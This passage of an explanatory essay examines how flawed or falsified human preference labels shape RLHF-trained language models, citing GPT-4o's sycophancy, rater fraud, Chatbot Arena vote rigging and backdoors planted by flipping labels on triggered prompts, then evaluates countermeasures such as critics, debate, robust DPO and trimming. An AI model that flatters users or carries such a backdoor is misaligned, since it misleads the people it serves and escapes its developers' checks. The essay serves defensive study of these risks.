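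Changing the weights of the reward signals can have this effect even if each signal scores answers as before. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering answers 1 point below honest ones, and the thumbs signal scores them 2 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, flattering answers get 0.4 points less reward than honest ones. If it has 60%, they get 0.2 points more. At an optimisation strength of 5, flattery that starts in 10% of answers falls to 1.5% with the 80% weighting and rises to 23% with the 60% weighting. These weights are invented, since OpenAI's accounts don't give the real ones.

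It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may each have contributed, although each had looked beneficial individually. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more definite account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

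The same investigation found that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The new signal was first used in April, so it can't explain the flattery in March. But OpenAI's first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of shaping its models, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some other way. Retraining the April update without the new signal would largely settle whether that signal made it sycophantic, but neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a test.

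#### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to make release decisions measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small share of users who received the new version with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

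According to OpenAI, the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off to some expert testers. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If users overrate flattering answers when they give a thumbs-up, they will probably overrate them in a comparison too. The expert testers could disagree because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles, not only by whether they enjoyed the conversation.

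Users preferred the update in tests but complained about it within days. The test results were averages, whereas the complaints came from the most vocal users. People may also like flattery in a single answer but find it annoying after several, and OpenAI admits that it didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

#### Biased approval, not an attack

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone submitted false ratings or coordinated their votes. The users in the A/B test also favoured the model, though they had no apparent reason to sabotage it. The flattery appeared in ordinary chats, without a trigger. Most of these users are best described as biased raters, because they could see the praise and liked it. Some were probably deceived as well. For example, someone who believes ChatGPT's praise for a hopeless business plan might withdraw their thumbs-up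 after losing money on it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases are a good reason to worry about a chatbot that validates everything, but we can't tell from them what effect the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal had, because the withdrawn update was available for less than a week and other versions of the model were in use before and after it.

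#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more influence, let volunteers try some models early, and weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily when training on feedback. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating of users.

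The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message was linked to a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year.

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors whom OpenAI pays to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make the model less sycophantic. Their ratings and criticism can correct a bias in users' ratings only if the contractors don't share that bias and work carefully.

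### Who does the rating

Raters may not have enough time to work carefully. In a survey of American data workers by the trade union CWA, more than half of those who received a time estimate for their tasks felt that it was often too short to do the work accurately. These are self-reports, and the workers' tasks included more than rating. Still, the finding suggests that the time pressure on raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments was not unrealistic.

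Some workers are also unqualified or not trying. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by Inc. magazine into Scale AI, which supplied training data to Google. Internal documents described a programme for expert contributors that filled with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. Former workers said that nobody verified degrees and that a manager once received 800 spammers at once. Scale AI disputed the story and said that it removed spam before delivering data to customers. Much of the spam was written text, which would do the most direct harm in supervised fine-tuning. Careless preference comparisons would mainly add random error.

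Raters who have a chatbot do their work, and so share its mistakes, are a bigger concern. OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to do this, but one contractor says in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) that people do it "all the time" and that companies have caught many of them. Supervisors are barred from using AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, so they look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. These clues help with written comments, but when a rater only picks one of two responses, there is no wording to inspect. The article gives no estimate of how many ratings come from chatbots.

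#### Accounts for sale

Companies may not know who their raters are. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes people trading verified accounts for Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale AI, and for similar services. Workers in poorer countries use these accounts to earn European or American wages, and hide their location by routing their internet traffic through a home connection in the right country. One dealer claimed to set up ten accounts a day, and another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his.

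Much of this evidence comes from what the dealers said about themselves, and one seller took $100 from the reporters but never delivered an account. Outlier says it verifies every contributor's identity and deactivates fraudulent accounts. The buyers appear to want wages rather than influence over a model, and many may rate as conscientiously as the people they replace.

The trade in rater accounts would make an attack easier to organise. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor used about 2,100 false labels, which is a lot for one rater but only about 53 per account if spread over 40 accounts. Having several raters judge each comparison also gives less protection if one person controls several of the accounts.

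#### The breach at Mercor

An attacker could also target the company that stores the data. In 2026, hackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library for connecting software to AI services. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed that it was affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (OECD, 2026) reports at least seven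 class-action lawsuits over exposed personal data.

These reports describe stolen data, not altered labels. Stolen data can still help an attacker poison a model, since the most efficient attack on DPO required a copy of the preference dataset. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that at least seven of Google's confidential manuals for contractors were exposed, and even leaked instructions could help a malicious rater give false labels that look reasonable. An intruder who could change a database as well as read it would be more dangerous.

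### Votes on public leaderboards

Some preference labels come from unscreened volunteers. Wen and colleagues, for example, trained one of their reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena. The site hides the models' names during voting and ranks the models by the votes, and a high rank is valuable publicity.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) examines how someone could rig votes to promote a chosen model. They first have to identify which models wrote the answers, and a classifier trained on the models' responses can often do this. Voting only when the chosen model appears is slow. Chatbot Arena has more than 190 models, so the chosen one appears in about 1% of comparisons, and moving it up a single place can take more than 10,000 attempts.

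The faster method is to rig every vote, including votes on comparisons where the chosen model doesn't appear. This works because Chatbot Arena calculates each AI model's score by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together. If the chosen model has usually beaten a rival, the fit tends to keep it above that rival, so votes that raise the rival's score also raise the chosen model's. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In one simulation, about 27,000 ordinary votes moved Microsoft's Phi-3-small up one place, while rigging moved it up 15.

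Rigging a ranking is much easier than corrupting a reward model. Five hundred votes can change a ranking because models with neighbouring ranks often have very similar scores. But 500 votes are only 0.03% of 1.7 million, far below the smallest share that Rando and Tramèr tested. A reward model also learns from the text of the answers, and votes cast to change a ranking may have no feature of the text in common. The risk would be greater if every rigged vote favoured one company's model, because the reward model could then learn to give that model's style higher scores.

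Someone who wanted to plant a backdoor would have to put a trigger into many prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena's defences include bot detection, limits on votes from each internet address and removal of duplicate prompts. Removing duplicates might not catch a phrase hidden in hundreds of different prompts. But Min and colleagues only simulated rigging, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* didn't investigate malicious voting, so neither shows that anyone has done this on the real site.

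### Has anyone poisoned a deployed model's ratings?

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone changing a deployed model by falsifying preference labels. The closest is the account of an anonymous contractor who had worked for various AI companies and told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage training, and sometimes chose at random. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

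They were probably right. If one rater in 300 always reverses the label, an 80% preference for the better response falls to 79.8%. A rater who always chooses the worst response also doesn't teach the model any particular behaviour. The confession does show that a rater may have the motive and opportunity to give false labels. A more patient saboteur could concentrate false labels on one topic or trigger.

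The lack of a confirmed case of deliberate poisoning in a deployed model is weak evidence that nobody has done it. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery even though it appeared in everyday conversations. Users noticed the flattery almost immediately, but they would rarely come across a backdoor, because it appears only when a prompt contains its trigger. If the trigger occurs by chance in one prompt in a million, a developer who tests the model on 100,000 ordinary prompts has about a 10% chance of including it at least once. Someone must then recognise the answer as more than an isolated mistake.

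Tracing a bad answer to its source is also difficult. The behaviour could come from pretraining text, fine-tuning examples or preference labels, and outsiders usually can't inspect any of these. The developer can, but may not be able to tell malice from error. A company that found an attack might prefer not to announce it.

The lack of publicly known attacks is more reassuring if a successful attack would probably have become public by now. If the chance of that is d, and false alarms are ignored, the lack of reports multiplies the odds that an attack has happened by 1 − d. Suppose someone initially puts the probability of an attack at 10%. For a conspicuous attack, such as making a chatbot praise the same brand in most of its answers, d might be 90%, and the lack of reports lowers the probability to about 1%. For a backdoor with a rare trigger, d might be only 5%, and the probability falls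 only to 9.5%.

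## Tests of countermeasures

A developer can limit the damage from wrong ratings even without knowing whether anyone has falsified them. A countermeasure can work at any of the four steps described earlier: production of the bad response, approval, generalisation and optimisation. However, most tests cover only one kind of wrong rating, and some measures that reduce the harm from one kind increase the harm from another.

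The earliest way to intervene is to keep the bad response rare before rating begins. Khalifa and colleagues did this by removing cheating examples, and Sanderson and colleagues did it with an honest DPO stage. Neither measure protects much against an attacker who supplies both the bad response and the false label.

### Checking the raters

Developers can ask several raters to judge each response and go with the majority. If three raters err independently, voting lowers a false approval rate of 20% to 10%. Wen and colleagues measured a rate of 48% for programs after RLHF, which voting would lower only to 47%. In one of their reading experiments the rate was 65%, and voting would raise it to 72% because most raters are wrong. These calculations overstate the benefit of voting, since real raters share errors.

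Another common check is to mix in comparisons with known answers and dismiss raters who get them wrong. Someone who clicks at random has about a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 right. But a malicious rater can pass by answering honestly whenever the trigger is absent. A rater who is easily deceived will also pass, unless the known errors are as hard to see as the ones in real responses.

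Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that uses the timing of labels to look for rater bias. If working conditions change what raters prefer, their choices should drift during a session, or shift for many raters at once after an event such as a new vendor policy. The audit is still only a plan. It could reveal a bias that changes over time, but not one that raters hold throughout.

### Separating the person who asks from the person who rates

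Shapira and colleagues predict that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when the person who writes a prompt also labels the responses. They call this the author-coupling conjecture. Someone who writes a mistaken claim into a prompt usually believes it and will tend to prefer the response that agrees, while an independent rater may not share the belief.

Suppose 30% of raters hold a misconception and choose the response endorsing it 80% of the time, while the others choose it 30% of the time. If those who hold the misconception write the prompts and label the responses, the endorsing response wins 80% of the labels and its reward is 1.4 points higher than the alternative's. If the developers assign raters at random, it wins 45% and its reward is 0.2 points lower. Optimisation would then make the endorsement rarer instead of more common.

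Separating the roles would not help if raters favour agreement because it seems kinder, since independent raters would think so too. Nor would it help with misconceptions that most people share. An independent rater may also know less about the subject than the person who asked, and so be easier to deceive. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture. A direct test would collect two labels for each comparison, one from the prompt's author and one from somebody else.

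Having raters label prompts written by other people should help more against a malicious rater who puts triggers in their own prompts, because honest raters would then label most of those prompts. Companies can't easily do this with thumbs-up ratings, because the user who rates a chat also wrote the prompt.

### Giving raters a critic

Another model may be able to point out the errors that deceive a rater. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

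McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code from OpenAI's RLHF pipeline. To create most of the training data for their critic, CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to optimise the critic with PPO.

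CriticGPT was itself trained with RLHF, so its raters could have been deceived too. Planting bugs in the programs reduced that risk, because the raters knew what a good critique had to mention. When the researchers left out the programs with planted bugs, the critics were much worse. The researchers suspect that raters agreed less about critiques when there was no known bug to check them against.

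On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments were more thorough than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that assisted reviewers outperformed unassisted ones 60% of the time, and that it was starting to build such critics into its labelling process.

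McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of it not code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers.

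This is good evidence that a single rater's approval can hide serious errors, but it doesn't mean that 24% of the "flawless" data was flawed. The critic's output determined which answers people reviewed, and its comments may have convinced some reviewers of problems that weren't there. The researchers lacked the resources to train a policy on assisted labels, so they had to assume that better reviews lead to a better model. They warn that a critic could remove some human biases while adding other consistent ones.

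#### When raters trust the assistant too much

Later experiments support that warning. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and moved their labels closer to the model's. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade a model, its F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) rose by as much as 0.56 in some categories. A developer could easily mistake this for an improvement in the model.

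*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared different forms of help for raters. Raters who saw the assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters on the items that the assistant got wrong. This form of help was also the best at getting raters to accept help when they should. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Optimisation could make this worse, because the policy would get the most reward from errors that the assistant overlooks.

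Debate gives the rater arguments on both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% after it, so they were still wrong about four times in ten. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise there, from 51% to 58%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a more cooperative method, in which models reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weaker judge can check.

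All of these methods help deceived raters, but a malicious rater can ignore the critic, and a biased one may see the flaw and still prefer the response.

### Training that expects false labels

Once the labels are in, developers can use a loss that allows for errors. *Provably Robust DPO* assumes that each label had the same probability ε of being reversed, independently of the others, and that the developer knows ε. Let ℓ be the ordinary DPO loss for a comparison as labelled, and ℓ′ the loss with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

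$$\hat\ell=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To see why this works, suppose the loss would be a with the true label and b with the false one. The recorded label is true with probability 1 − ε and false with probability ε, so the numerator averages

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)a-\varepsilon b\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)b-\varepsilon a\big]=(1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

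The terms in b cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves a, the loss on the true label. The method removes the average effect of false labels without identifying which labels are false.

The paper proves that the trained policy approaches the optimal one as the number of labels grows, provided that the policy depends in a simple way on a fixed list of features and the starting model's responses cover those features well. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, training takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would with clean data, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

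In one test, the researchers trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, while the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Applying the correction to a reward model before PPO raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

#### Why the correction fails against concentrated flips

If a share q of the labels on a prompt favours a response, the corrected loss leads the policy to treat the true share as

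$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

In the earlier example, flipping 20% of labels at random cut the secure script's share from 80% to 68%. The correction restores it to exactly 80%.

The label-noise correction fails against the malicious rater who reverses every label on the 1% of prompts with a trigger. The overall flip rate is then 1%, so the developer sets ε to 0.01. On the triggered prompts, 80% of the recorded labels favour the insecure script. The correction treats a few of the labels as accidental flips and raises this to 80.6%, which trains the policy to favour the insecure script slightly more strongly.

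A developer who mistakes bias for noise has a similar problem. If 60% of raters really prefer the insecure script and the developer sets ε to 10%, the correction raises the estimated preference to 62.5%. At an optimisation strength of 5, the script's share of answers then rises from 10% to 59%, compared with 46% without the correction.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* compares countermeasures directly. The researchers reversed the labels on 30% of 160,000 comparisons taken from Reddit and trained simplified policies on the resulting data. The table gives each policy's KL divergence from one trained on the original labels, measured over fixed sets of candidate responses, where lower is better.

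| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with an extra penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with an extra penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction was the best method against random flips and the worst against both attacks because of how it changes the gradient. In ordinary DPO, a label has little influence once the policy agrees with it. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every label's weight in the gradient, or 0.75 at a flip rate of 30%, so a false label keeps influencing training long after the policy has learned it. True labels on similar comparisons outweigh the false ones when flips are random, but they may not when an attacker concentrates the flips.

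The paper's own proposal is trimming, in which the developer chooses an upper limit K on the number of false labels, then removes the K comparisons whose reversal would change the training gradient most. The size of that change depends on how different the two responses are, not on which one won, so the developer doesn't have to guess which labels are false. For the simplified policies, the paper proves a limit on how far up to K flipped labels can move the result, as long as training stays within a bounded region.

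Trimming also discards honest data. When no labels were false, removing 48,000 comparisons moved the policy by 0.018. In the targeted attack, trimming caught only 42% of the false labels and helped only when combined with an extra penalty for leaving the starting policy, which produced most of the improvement. The poisoning experiments typically falsified between 0.5% and 5% of labels, and at low rates trimming can distort the policy more than the attack would. Both trimming and the correction use honest ratings as the standard, so they don't correct any bias in those ratings.

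### Looking for the trigger

Checks of overall label quality miss a rare trigger, but checking each phrase separately might find it. Suppose a reward model trained on trusted labels agrees with 73% of honest labels. If the labels on 212 comparisons containing the trigger were reversed, the model would agree with only about 27% of them. That gap is about 15 standard errors, large enough to detect even when checking millions of phrases.

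This calculation has not been tested in an audit, and it assumes the trigger is a fixed phrase that honest prompts rarely contain. If the trigger were a topic or a common word such as "How", the signal would be weaker, because honest labels would dilute the false ones.

The filters that Sun and colleagues tried on coding feedback failed. The probe that recognised a backdoored model's flawed programs worked far better, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger may never get the model to produce such a program.

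### Limiting what optimisation can do

If the reward model has already learned to favour a bad response, the developer can raise β to keep the policy closer to the starting model, but this also gives up some of the improvement that RLHF was supposed to bring. Shapira and colleagues look for a more selective remedy, the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum among those that show the bad behaviour no more often than the starting model.

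Their solution leaves the policy unchanged if RLHF doesn't raise the behaviour's frequency above p, the base frequency. Otherwise, the responses fall into two groups, those with the behaviour and those without. Changing the proportions within either group would add divergence without changing the group's total probability, so the closest policy only scales each group as a whole. It scales down the group with the behaviour until the behaviour's frequency is back at p, because going further would add more divergence.

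RLHF multiplied the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀, so the correction has to divide them by the same ratio. Each response has the weight e^{r/β}, so this amounts to subtracting a constant from the reward of every bad response:

$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)\,g(x,y),\qquad \lambda(x)=\max\!\Big(0,\;\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big).$$

In the example where 60% of raters prefer the insecure script, the penalty λ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points. With it, the script stays at 10% of answers at any optimisation strength, instead of rising to 46% or 87%.

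The correction holds the frequency of the behaviour steady but doesn't remove it. A backdoored model that already complies with 90% of triggered requests can go on doing so. The correction also doesn't stop the bad responses from becoming more convincing. In the earlier example where raters usually choose a polished tenth of the insecure scripts, a penalty of 2.35 points at strength 1 keeps insecure scripts at 10% of answers, but the polished share of those scripts rises from a tenth to 94%.

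The larger difficulty is that g must be known during training. A detector must decide whether each response the policy samples shows the bad behaviour. This detector could be an AI judge, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity. For sycophancy, the developer must also know whether the user's belief is false, or the penalty would discourage agreement with true statements. Shapira and colleagues note that agreement is often implicit, which makes a neutral answer hard to tell from a mild endorsement, and that optimisation may exploit the detector's mistakes.

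Insecure scripts can become more common even if the detector misses only a few of them. For example, if it misses one kind that makes up a tenth of insecure scripts, then at strength 10 insecure scripts rise from 10% of answers to 43%, and about six in seven of them are the kind it misses. The developer can't build a detector for an unknown backdoor.

Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction is the smallest possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Calculating λ separately for each prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single value for all prompts where the user is wrong. This would keep average sycophancy steady but allow it to rise on some prompts and fall on others.

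### Replacing human raters

Shapira and colleagues also see their results as support for feedback that doesn't come from people. Scoring a program with tests avoids relying on raters who may like flattery or have a motive for sabotage. This is an advantage where developers can write a complete test, but the risk moves to whoever writes the test and anyone who can alter it. An incomplete test makes the same mistake every time, which is how GRPO reinforced cheating that had been rare.

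AI judges can assess work that no simple test covers, but they also miss some kinds of error. In *CARGO* (2026), two copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b labelled 40 items using written guidelines, with a third copy to settle disagreements. They labelled all 30 items in three of the categories correctly. In the fourth, which contained errors of procedure such as a deleted step, they caught only three out of ten, although the guidelines included a worked example of exactly this failure. The two copies disagreed on only one of the 40 items. Ten items is a small sample, but the result shows that AI judges can agree closely while missing the same errors.

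If a developer uses one AI judge for every label, the judge's bias affects all of them, whereas human raters differ somewhat in what they miss. Screening by an AI judge did not reliably prevent harm in Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users.

Debate can make an AI judge harder to fool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker model judged a stronger model's answers using an opponent's arguments against them. The judge's performance stayed stable during training, but the stronger model's accuracy levelled off below what training on known answers achieved. The method also needs more computing power. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games, where debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it supervised. Every method did worse as the supervised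 system grew stronger.

Google DeepMind's researchers suggest combining human and AI labelling, and *Human-AI Complementarity* reports results for a set of items on which the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower. Sending only such items to people reserves their time for cases where the AI is unsure, but it doesn't catch the AI's confident mistakes, because no person would see them.

Human judgement is hardest to replace where no one can state the right answer in advance. A proof checker can verify a proof, but it can't judge whether advice to a grieving person was kind, or which of two accurate summaries a reader would find more useful. Here, people's preferences are part of what the model is supposed to learn. The debate-training paper notes that value judgements and questions without a clear answer may behave differently from the tasks it tested. People are also needed to decide what a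 rule should check. For example, a program can easily find a line that switches off a certificate check, but someone must first realise that it should look for one.
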